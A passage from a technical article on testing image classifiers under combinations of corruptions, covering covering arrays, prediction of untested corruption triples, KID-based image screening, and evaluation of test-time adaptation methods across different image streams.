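| 2 | 9 | 36 |
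| 3 | 27 | 216 |
| 4 | 81 | 1,296 |
| 6 | 729 | 46,656 |
| 15 | 14,348,907 | about 470 billion |

Testing every combination of four corruptions at six levels each on 10,000 photographs takes about 13 million classifications. If that is too many, a tester can use a small set of combinations that still includes every pair of levels from any two corruptions, or measure the simpler combinations and predict the results for the rest.

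### Every pair of levels in nine runs

Software testers have the same problem, since a program may fail only when two particular settings coincide. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes a NASA application in which a single setting triggered 67% of the failures. Combinations of up to two settings accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. Combinatorial interaction testing therefore aims to include every small combination of settings instead of every full one.

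The plan for such a test is called a covering array. Each row is one run, and for any two columns, every pair of levels occurs together in at least one row. The array below comes from a handbook by NIST, the US standards institute, with corruptions and severities filled in. It covers four corruptions at three levels each in nine runs, instead of the 81 needed to test every combination.

| Run | Fog | Darkness | Blur | Noise |
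|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Four corruptions form six pairs, and with three levels per corruption, each pair has nine combinations of levels, or 54 in total. Each run covers six of these, so nine runs can cover all 54 only if no combination repeats, as is the case here. With six levels per corruption, covering every pair's combinations takes at least 36 runs, while testing every combination of all four corruptions takes 1,296.

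Finding the smallest possible array is a hard computing problem in general, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, so practical tools build arrays that are nearly the smallest. NIST's ACTS tool builds arrays that cover all combinations of two to six factors and lets the tester exclude impossible combinations, such as bright sunshine at night.

### What nine results cannot separate

Suppose a classifier scores 90% on clean images and none of the four corruptions harms it alone. Its only weakness is darkness at severity 4 combined with noise at severity 4, which lowers its score by 30 points. The plan exposes this weakness because run 3, the only run with that pair, scores 60% while the other eight score 90%.

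The nine results don't identify the cause, though. The three runs without fog average 80%, while the runs with fog at severity 2 or 4 average 90%, so fog seems to help. Blur at severity 4 seems to lower accuracy by 10 points, although it is harmless. Adding up these false single effects reproduces all nine results exactly, so a statistical analysis would find no sign of an interaction.

The reason is that nine results are too few. As NIST explains, a corruption with three levels has two effects to estimate (the change at each of the two levels above none), and an interaction between two such corruptions has four. Four corruptions therefore have eight single effects, and estimating these and the overall average takes all nine results. The six pairwise interactions would need another 24. The plan also has no sets with only one corruption. Run 1 is clean and every other run has three corruptions,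 so the tester can't calculate a no-interaction prediction.

Follow-up tests can find the cause in this example. Darkness, blur and noise at severity 4 each appear in two other runs that scored 90%, so the remaining possible causes are their three pairs and the full triple. Testing each pair on its own would show that the cause is darkness with noise, and would bring the total to 12 test sets.

Real results are seldom so clear. A program usually passes or fails a test, but a classifier loses some accuracy in almost every run, so a five-point interaction effect could easily go unnoticed among the effects of single corruptions. The software figures may not carry over to image corruptions either. Even for software, Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. A covering array is therefore best used as a quick search for severe failures when there are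 too many corruptions to test every pair separately.

### Pairs missing from the training images

The same idea can help a tester decide which pairs to prioritize. A training set might contain foggy days and clear nights but no foggy nights. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) measures such gaps as the share of value pairs in one dataset that never occur in another.

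Researchers trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position on a map made by a second network. An image counted as uncovered if any two of its feature values never appeared together in the training images. When the digits were rotated 45 degrees, the network labelled 49% of covered images correctly but only 18% of uncovered ones.

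The result depends heavily on the choice of features. Without the map position, coverage had no correlation with error. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) tested six other datasets and found that the usefulness of coverage varied a lot between them. Missing pairs are a reason to run a test, but the test is still needed to measure the error.

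### Predicting triples from singles and pairs

TestifAI, the framework whose chi-square test for independence omits clean accuracy, also offers a way to predict untested combinations. For three corruptions at severities 0 to 5, it works as follows:

1. Run the 91 of the 216 tests that have at most two corruptions (1 clean, 15 single and 75 paired). Process the images in batches of 100 and stop a test early once its accuracy settles.
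2. For every image classified, record the severities and whether the answer was right.
3. Train a random forest on these records. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, here 100. Each tree sorts the records with yes-or-no questions, such as whether noise is above severity 2, and its prediction is the share of right answers in the group it reaches. The forest averages the trees.
4. Use the forest to predict accuracy on the 125 triples.

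The tester can then get the average accuracy over any group of tests, such as those with blur above severity 2. With four corruptions, only 171 of the 1,296 tests use two or fewer, so the forest has to predict accuracy on the 500 tests with three corruptions and the 625 with all four.

Arif and colleagues evaluated the method on four image tasks and one language task. They also ran every test in full, so that they could compare the predictions with measured accuracies. Two of the tasks were image classification under familiar corruptions:

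| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 small photographs | 12,630 German traffic signs |
| Classifier | WideResNet-28-10 | CNN-SE |
| Clean accuracy | 94.7% | 97.6% |
| Corruptions | shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression | darkening, codec errors, Gaussian blur |
| Classifications for all 216 tests | 2.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Singles and pairs only | 900,000 | 1.1 million |
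| With early stopping | 845,000 | 458,000 |

On CIFAR-10, every prediction was within 5 percentage points of the measured accuracy. Errors on GTSRB were larger and more variable. Across the five tasks, over 90% of the errors were within 10 points, and Arif and colleagues report an error of less than 7% for average accuracy over a region. They also report needing 60 to 80% fewer classifications.

Skipping the triples accounts for 58 points of that saving, and early stopping adds little on CIFAR-10 but a lot on GTSRB. The stopping rule probably explains the difference. It requires accuracy to change by less than half a point from batch to batch over a window of three. In a batch of 100 images, accuracy changes only in whole points, so testing stops early only if successive batches have the same number of right answers. This is common when accuracy is near 100% or near zero, and rare in between.

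Early stopping makes interactions harder to measure, because tests that stop at different points cover different numbers of photographs, which weakens the image-by-image comparison. Using the same fixed sample of photographs in every test avoids this.

### How good are the predictions?

The headline figures make the task look easier than it is because the 216 tests include the 91 used to train the forest, where its errors should be close to zero. If 10% of all errors exceed 10 points and all of those are on triples, the forest is off by more than 10 points on about 17% of the triples.

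Averaging over a region also lets overestimates and underestimates cancel. Even so, the error reached 10.9 points on one task in the region where all three severities are 3 or higher, so the 7% figure can't apply to every region. That region contains only triples, and testers most need reliable predictions there.

Random forests are particularly bad at predicting accuracy on severe triples. A forest's predictions are averages of the accuracies in its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest of them. In the earlier example with fog, darkness and noise, the classifier scored 85%, 70% and 68% on the three pairs and 50% on all three corruptions together. A forest trained on the singles and pairs would predict at least 68% for the triple, which is at least 18 points too high.

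A formula can go lower. The three-way version of the retained-share rule, which predicted 58% for this example, is

a(FDN) = a(FD) × a(FN) × a(DN) × a(clean) / [a(F) × a(D) × a(N)].

Its prediction is still too high, but by only 8 points.

The paper is unclear about whether the forest overestimates accuracy in practice. It defines the error as predicted minus measured accuracy, so a positive error should mean an overestimate, but the text calls positive errors underestimates. The direction is worth checking against the underlying results before anyone relies on it.

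The researchers also chose the forest's settings by picking the version with the lowest error on a validation set of measured triples. Someone who uses the method to avoid measuring triples can't do this, and may get worse predictions. If the validation triples also counted towards the final results, the reported errors are too low.

The forest's settings are also odd, because every tree trains on all the data and considers every corruption at each split. This removes the usual sources of variety between trees, so the 100 trees are probably almost identical and the forest gains little over a single decision tree.

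The most important missing evidence is a comparison with a simple rule. Arif and colleagues use multiplication to motivate their method, but they don't report how well multiplication would have predicted their triples, with or without the correction for clean accuracy. They could make this comparison with the measurements they already have. Without it, the results show that singles and pairs contain useful information about triples, but not that a random forest is the best way to use it.

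To compare two ways of choosing which tests to run, one forest was trained on tests taken in order, with singles first, then pairs, then triples, and another on the same number of tests drawn at random from the whole design. Over ten repetitions, the ordered choice gave lower errors and needed fewer tests. For most tasks, 20 to 30% of the design was enough for good predictions.

This supports starting with singles and pairs, although the comparison isn't quite fair. Each forest predicted the results of the tests it wasn't trained on, which were mostly triples for the ordered forest and a mixture for the random one. Testing both on the same reserved triples would have made the comparison fair. Adding some measured triples to the training data improved the predictions further, and Arif and colleagues recommend doing so if three corruptions may interact in ways that pairs don't reveal.

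### Screening out unrealistic images

A plan or a prediction can include combinations that no camera would produce, or that hide the object. *Test Input Validation for Vision based DL Systems*, a 2025 paper on screening test images, warns that these invalid images can make test results misleading. People can check the labels for a few combinations but not for 1,296, so an automatic first screen would be useful.

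TestifAI uses Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed for judging image generators. KID compares two sets of images, here the clean and the corrupted ones. A network called Inception turns each image into a list of d numbers, its features. The similarity of two lists x and y is

k(x, y) = (x·y / d + 1)³,

where x·y is the sum of the products of matching entries. *Generative Image Restoration and Super-Resolution using Physics-Informed Synthetic Data for Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2025) gives the rest of the calculation:

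KID = average k within the clean set + average k within the corrupted set − 2 × average k between the sets.

If the clean and corrupted sets have the same distribution of features, the expected KID is zero. Larger values mean the corrupted set looks less like the clean one. KID is more reliable on small samples than the Fréchet Inception Distance, so it suits tests that stop early.

For a set of driving photographs, Arif and colleagues judged by eye that images were generally valid up to a KID of about 0.06. Adding up severities would be a poor way to screen combinations for validity, because two combinations with the same total of 10 fell on opposite sides of this limit. Severities of 1, 1, 3 and 5 gave a KID of 0.044, while severities of 1, 4, 5 and 0 gave 0.088.

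A serious limitation of KID is that it doesn't reliably indicate how recognisable an individual image is. In the paper's CIFAR-10 examples, shot noise at severity 3 had a KID of 0.209, and all four corruptions at severity 1 had a KID of 0.146. The paper applied both combinations to two photographs. Some of the resulting images were recognisable and others weren't, even at the same KID, and some images with the higher KID were easier to recognise than images with the lower one.

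This is expected because KID gives one score to a whole set. A large bus may stay recognisable under a combination of corruptions that makes a small bird unrecognisable, but both images get the same score. The 0.06 threshold doesn't transfer between datasets either, since some recognisable CIFAR-10 images scored far above it.

TestifAI can also predict KID for untested combinations. The average error was close to zero on CIFAR-10 but about 0.1 on GTSRB, which is too large for screening combinations with a threshold near 0.06.

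The choice of measure also affects which failures a tester finds. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) searched for combinations that greatly lower accuracy while keeping images close to the originals. They tested all 1,296 combinations of speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation on an image classifier with 86.7% accuracy on clean images. They then kept each combination that no other beat on one goal without doing worse on the other.

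| Similarity measure | One corruption | Two | Three | Four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 9 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 27 |
| KID | 4 | 7 | 14 | 2 | 27 |

Most of the combinations selected using SSIM, which compares local structure, have one or two corruptions, while more than half of those selected using KID have three. A tester who used only one measure could draw the wrong conclusion about whether combinations of three matter.

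The TestNav search method found these combinations sooner than random selection did, but across its image, language and code tasks it still had to test between 36% and 89% of all combinations to find every one on the list. It is more useful for finding a few bad cases early than for finding all of them with few tests.

### A plan for a limited budget

Suppose that a tester has four corruptions at five severities and can afford about 100 test sets instead of 1,296. A reasonable plan is:

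1. **Reserve the triples.** Four corruptions form four triples, each with 27 combinations of severities 1 to 3, or 108 in all. Draw 20 of these at random before testing anything. Higher severities are more likely to hide the object.
2. **Run the clean set and all 20 single-corruption sets.** These show which corruptions matter and supply the no-interaction predictions.
3. **Run selected pairs.** Testing all six pairs at severities 1 to 3 takes 54 sets. If that is too many, give priority to pairs that are common in use, missing from the training images, or likely to strengthen each other physically, such as low contrast followed by noise.
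4. **Predict the reserved triples before measuring them.** Use the retained-share formula above and at least one other rule. A random forest is worth adding only if it does better than these.
5. **Measure the 20 triples and compare.** Report the average error, the largest error and whether the predictions were too high or too low. Have people check a sample of the images, whatever their KID.

This takes 95 test sets. With 10,000 photographs, that is 950,000 classifications, about 7% of the full design. If the tester drops some pairs in step 3, the reserved triples should come only from triples whose three pairs all remain.

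The tester should decide in advance on the largest acceptable error, say 5 points. If all 20 predictions are within that limit, the tester can be about 95% confident that no more than one in seven of the 108 triples would have a larger error. If several predictions for the same three corruptions fail, measuring all 27 of their combinations is better than continuing to adjust the formula.

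## Testing classifiers that adapt to incoming images

The tests so far assume a fixed classifier, but some classifiers change while in use. Test-time adaptation updates a classifier using the unlabelled images it receives, so a network trained on clear photographs can adjust to fog. The classifier's accuracy then depends on the images themselves, which ones arrive together, and their order.

### How one image can change another's label

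The simplest form of adaptation uses batch normalisation, a step built into many networks. A network processes images in groups called batches and describes each image by a list of numbers, its features. Batch normalisation rescales each feature x:

normalised value = (x − m) / s,

where m is the feature's mean and s its standard deviation. A fixed classifier uses values of m and s stored from training. An adaptive one recalculates them from the current batch.

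A hypothetical classifier uses a single feature and predicts "bus" if the normalised value is positive and "car" if it is negative. The feature is 12 for clean bus images and 8 for clean car images, so the stored mean is 10 and the stored standard deviation is 2. Fog lowers every value by 6, and noise raises it by 6. Each batch has as many buses as cars.

| Image | Feature | Normalised with stored values | Normalised in a fog-only or noise-only batch | Normalised in a half-and-half batch |
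|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy bus | 6 | −2 | +1 | −0.6 |
| Foggy car | 2 | −4 | −1 | −1.3 |
| Noisy bus | 18 | +4 | +1 | +1.3 |
| Noisy car | 14 | +2 | −1 | +0.6 |

The fixed classifier labels every foggy vehicle a car and every noisy one a bus, so it scores 50% whether batches contain one corruption or both. The adaptive classifier scores 100% on fog-only batches, where the mean is 4, and 100% on noise-only batches, where it is 16. In a half-and-half batch, the two shifts cancel and the mean returns to 10, so it scores 50%. A fixed classifier's pooled accuracy always equals the average of its separate accuracies, but the adaptive classifier's is half that average here, even though the images are the same.

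The mix of classes in a batch also matters. If a batch contained only foggy images of buses, every normalised value would be zero, and the classifier could not classify the images.

Most vision transformers normalise each image by itself, which removes this dependence. But many adaptation methods also change the network's weights. Tent, a widely used method from 2021, adjusts the scale and shift that follow each normalisation step, so as to reduce the average entropy of the predictions:

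entropy = −[p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …],

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the network gives to the classes. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 95–5 prediction 0.20. Reducing entropy makes the network more confident whether or not it is right, and the changes carry over to later batches.

### Four ways to present the same corruptions

The order and grouping in which images reach a classifier make up a test stream. Four streams are common:

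| Stream | Corruptions per image | What affects the score besides the images |
|---|---|---|
| One corruption at a time, with a reset to the original weights before each | One | Batches that all share a corruption |
| Corruptions in succession, with no reset | One | Changes left over from earlier corruptions |
| Corruptions shuffled within batches | One | The mixture in each batch, and accumulated changes |
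| Compound corruptions that change gradually | Usually two | The speed of change, and accumulated changes |

The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one condition gradually replaces another, so batches near the transition contain images from both.

Resetting the network before each test isolates the effect of each corruption. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, started a fresh copy of a network for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 images in batches of 200. At severity 5, average accuracy was 56.5% for the fixed network, 79.6% with recalculated batch statistics, and 81.4% with Tent. Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 conditions, all of them mild changes such as slight brightening, where the fixed network was already at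 least 90% accurate. These losses came from adapting to images that needed no correction. The gains may be smaller when batches mix corruptions, because every batch in this test contained only one.

### What shuffling costs

*SloMo-Fast* (Iftee, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 15 corruptions in several streams. The table gives the paper's error rates as accuracies. The ROID method keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones.

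| Stream | CIFAR-10-C: fixed | Tent | ROID | ImageNet-C: fixed | Tent | ROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset before each corruption | 56.5% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 18.0% | 42.7% | 47.4% |
| In succession | 56.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 18.0% | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| Shuffled | 56.5% | 55.9% | 71.6% | 18.0% | 13.6% | 30.5% |

The fixed network's accuracy is the same in every stream, so the images cannot explain the differences. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent loses its entire gain of about 25 points when the images are shuffled. On ImageNet-C, ROID scores 15 points lower with shuffling than in succession, which suggests that the mixture within batches is responsible. Tent's 17.5% in succession is less certain, because another table in the paper gives 37.4% for what appears to be the same test.

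Shuffling seems to do less harm to a vision transformer. In *Dance Across Shifts* (2026), EATA, which updates only on confident and varied predictions, scored 50.2% on ImageNet-C when the corruptions came in succession and 48.2% when they were shuffled. The paper's own method went from 55.9% to 55.4%, and the fixed network scored 39.7% both times. But CoTTA, which trains on averaged predictions, scored 10.7% on the shuffled images. This transformer doesn't use batch statistics, so CoTTA's weight updates must have made it less accurate than the fixed network.

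### MoETTA and its mixed benchmarks

In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that shuffled corruptions pull a network's weights in different directions. They used Tent to adapt a vision transformer to each ImageNet-C corruption and compared the resulting weight changes. The average cosine similarity was 0.69, where 1 would mean identical directions.

Their method therefore keeps several sets of normalisation weights, called experts, and a small router chooses one expert for each image at each layer. An extra term in the training objective encourages the router to use all the experts. The ImageNet-C experiments used nine experts.

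They tested it on three shuffled streams, in batches of 64. The "classical" stream has all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5. "Potpourri" adds artistic renderings, sketches and a set of photographs that earlier classifiers misclassified, and "potpourri+" also adds the clean ImageNet validation images. All three streams pool images with different corruptions rather than combining corruptions on one image.

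| Stream | Images | Fixed | Tent | EATA | MoETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 750,000 | 55.5% | 63.2% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Potpourri | 838,389 | 54.2% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.1% |
| Potpourri+ | 888,389 | 55.9% | 62.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |

The image counts are based on the assumption that each stream uses its source datasets in full. If that is correct, subtraction shows that the fixed network scored about 43% on the images added in potpourri and 85% on the clean images. Subtraction would not work for the adaptive methods, because adding sketches to a batch may change their predictions on foggy photographs.

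MoETTA's lead is clear, but the table does not show how much accuracy MoETTA loses when corruptions are mixed, because Fan and colleagues did not test it on one corruption at a time. They cite such a comparison for an earlier method, whose accuracy fell from 71.3% on single corruptions to 65.9% on mixed ones. If both tests used the same images, that loss presumably comes from the mixed stream.

The evidence that the experts are essential is weaker than it looks. Without them, MoETTA's accuracy on the classical stream fell to 22.4%, but Tent, which also has no experts, scored 63.2%. The learning rate (the size of each update) may partly explain the gap, since Tent's accuracy fell to 53.6% at MoETTA's rate of 0.001. Fan and colleagues also chose the baselines' learning rates by their accuracy on the classical stream, which can't be measured without labels.

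### Continuously Changing Corruptions

Adaptation can also gradually reduce accuracy. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) call a classifier "collapsed" once its accuracy drops below that of the original, non-adapting version. They built the Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark to detect collapse over long runs.

CCC applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each image, one after the other. Press and colleagues divided the usual severity scale into steps of 0.25, which gives 21 levels from 0 to 5. In a transition from blur to noise, the stream starts with blur alone. Each step either weakens the blur by 0.25 or strengthens the noise by 0.25, until only noise remains. The stream then moves from noise to a third corruption, and so on. Only the images at the ends of a transition carry a single corruption.

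To keep the difficulty steady, Press and colleagues first measured a fixed ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs under every combination. The 15 corruptions form 210 ordered pairs, each with 21 × 21 severity settings, for a total of just over 463 million corrupted images. For each transition, an algorithm then chose the path through the severity settings whose average accuracy was closest to a target of 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard).

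Each step lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, which are randomly cropped and flipped. These three speeds and three orders of corruptions give nine runs per difficulty, each of 7.5 million images. At medium difficulty, a transition has 34 steps on average, so at 2,000 images per step it takes about 68,000 images, and a run contains about 110 transitions.

The 2023 results on the medium setting, for a ResNet-50, were:

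| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed network | 17.3% |
| Batch statistics only | 27.9% |
| Tent | 1.4% |
| ETA (updates on confident, varied predictions) | 1.1% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights) | 35.4% |
| RDumb (ETA with a reset every 1,000 batches) | 38.9% |

The sequence caused Tent's collapse. Tent recalculates the same batch statistics that gave 27.9% on their own, so its further loss must come from the weight updates. The gap between ETA and RDumb is stronger evidence, since resetting is the main difference between them. Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, while RDumb resets every 64,000.

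A shorter test would have missed some of this. ETA scored 43.8% on 750,000 successive ImageNet-C images and showed no sign of collapse. The dataset also matters. Press and colleagues found that Tent did not collapse on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images, so the stable results that Guha Majumdar and Saha report for a stream of 256 batches are weak evidence of stability on larger tasks.

### What constant difficulty hides

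Holding difficulty constant makes a decline in accuracy easy to interpret. In an ordinary sequence of corruptions, accuracy may fall simply because a harder corruption, such as strong contrast loss, follows an easier one, such as mild brightening. In CCC, the fixed network's accuracy barely changes, so a steady fall in an adaptive network's accuracy suggests a problem with the adaptation.

As with other sets matched by difficulty, the design hides interactions in the fixed network, because the algorithm lowers the severities of an unusually harmful pair. The calibration measurements still contain this information, because they cover the same 5,000 photographs clean, with each corruption alone, and with every pair in both orders. This is a full crossed design for two corruptions, so anyone with those accuracies could compare each pair with its no-interaction prediction before the algorithm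 adjusts the severities.

### Long streams in 2026

Resetting a network only when needed now works better than resetting it on a fixed schedule. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset a network only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, an early sign of collapse. They start with the layers nearest the output and reset more layers if the concentration is worse. Adding this method to ROID on a ResNet-50 gave 42.8% accuracy on medium CCC, compared with 40.1% for fixed resets. On hard CCC it gave 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for fixed resets, 12.5% for ROID alone and 1.3% for the network without adaptation.

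Lim and colleagues also randomized how long each corruption lasted. In one hard run with regular durations, fixed resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%. With random durations, fixed resets lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0%. Adaptive resets gave 21.2% with regular durations and 21.6% with random ones. The benefit of fixed resets therefore depends on the timing of the corruptions.

Vision transformers can collapse too. The CMF method raised one transformer's accuracy from 41.7% to 51.5% on medium CCC but lowered it from 14.8% to 1.8% on hard CCC.

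Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, isolate the effect of length by repeating one ImageNet-C sequence 20 times. They studied methods in which one copy of the network, the student, learns to match the predictions of another, the teacher. The teacher's weights are usually a moving average of the student's:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student.

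With the usual β of 0.999, the original weights' direct share of the teacher falls to 37% after 1,000 batches and below 1% after 5,000. The student's mistakes gradually enter the teacher and then affect the student's further training. With a simple matching objective, accuracy was 27.3% over one pass and 7.9% over 20. The passes repeated the same corruptions, so this drop in accuracy came from the length of the sequence. With the teacher's weights frozen, accuracy was 28.8% over one pass and 31.3% over 20. The fixed network scored 18.0% in both tests.

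### Controls for an adaptive classifier

A tester can separate these causes by running three copies of the classifier on every stream. A frozen copy shows the effect of the images. A copy that only recalculates batch statistics shows the effect of the batches, as long as it keeps nothing from one batch to the next. The fully adaptive copy adds the effect of accumulated updates.

The frozen copy can also reveal errors in the test. Its accuracy should be identical whether the same corrupted files arrive grouped by corruption or shuffled together, as *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes for its frozen baseline. The tester should run the frozen copy on each stream instead of copying an earlier result. Iftee and colleagues list the same 82.0% error for their frozen network in a "gradual" stream as in the severity-5 streams. If the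 gradual stream includes milder severities, as such streams usually do, the frozen network should have had a lower error on it.

All the streams should come from the same photographs. For fog and noise, the tester can reuse the four versions from the two-by-two crossed design and present:

- each version by itself, with a reset before each
- fog followed by noise, and noise followed by fog, without a reset
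- the foggy and noisy versions shuffled together
- a gradual change from fog through the combination to noise.

The gradual stream needs extra versions of the images at intermediate severities. Batch size and the mix of classes should stay the same throughout. Shuffling two sets together doubles the length of the stream, so the tester should reset the classifier halfway through to give each run the same number of updates.

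A classifier that adapts to incoming images should be tested on more than one order, because the order can change its answers. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses ten random orders of the corruptions and warns that the choice of order may change how methods rank. *Covariance-aware Scoring* (2026) shuffles the images into five orders and reports the mean and standard deviation. Repeating the whole run matters because resampling the saved answers cannot show how a different order would have changed them, although resampling works for a fixed classifier.

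When a classifier adapts to incoming images, mixed batches can make corruptions appear to interact when they don't. Suppose that an adaptive classifier, reset before each set, scores 94% on clean images, 92% in fog, 88% under noise and 86% under both. Adding the fog and noise drops predicts 86% for the combination, so there is no interaction under that rule. If the tester instead took the fog and noise scores from a shuffled stream, they might be 87% and 80%, and the prediction would be 73%. The corruptions would then seem to weaken each other by 13 points, only because the single-corruption images had arrived in mixed batches.
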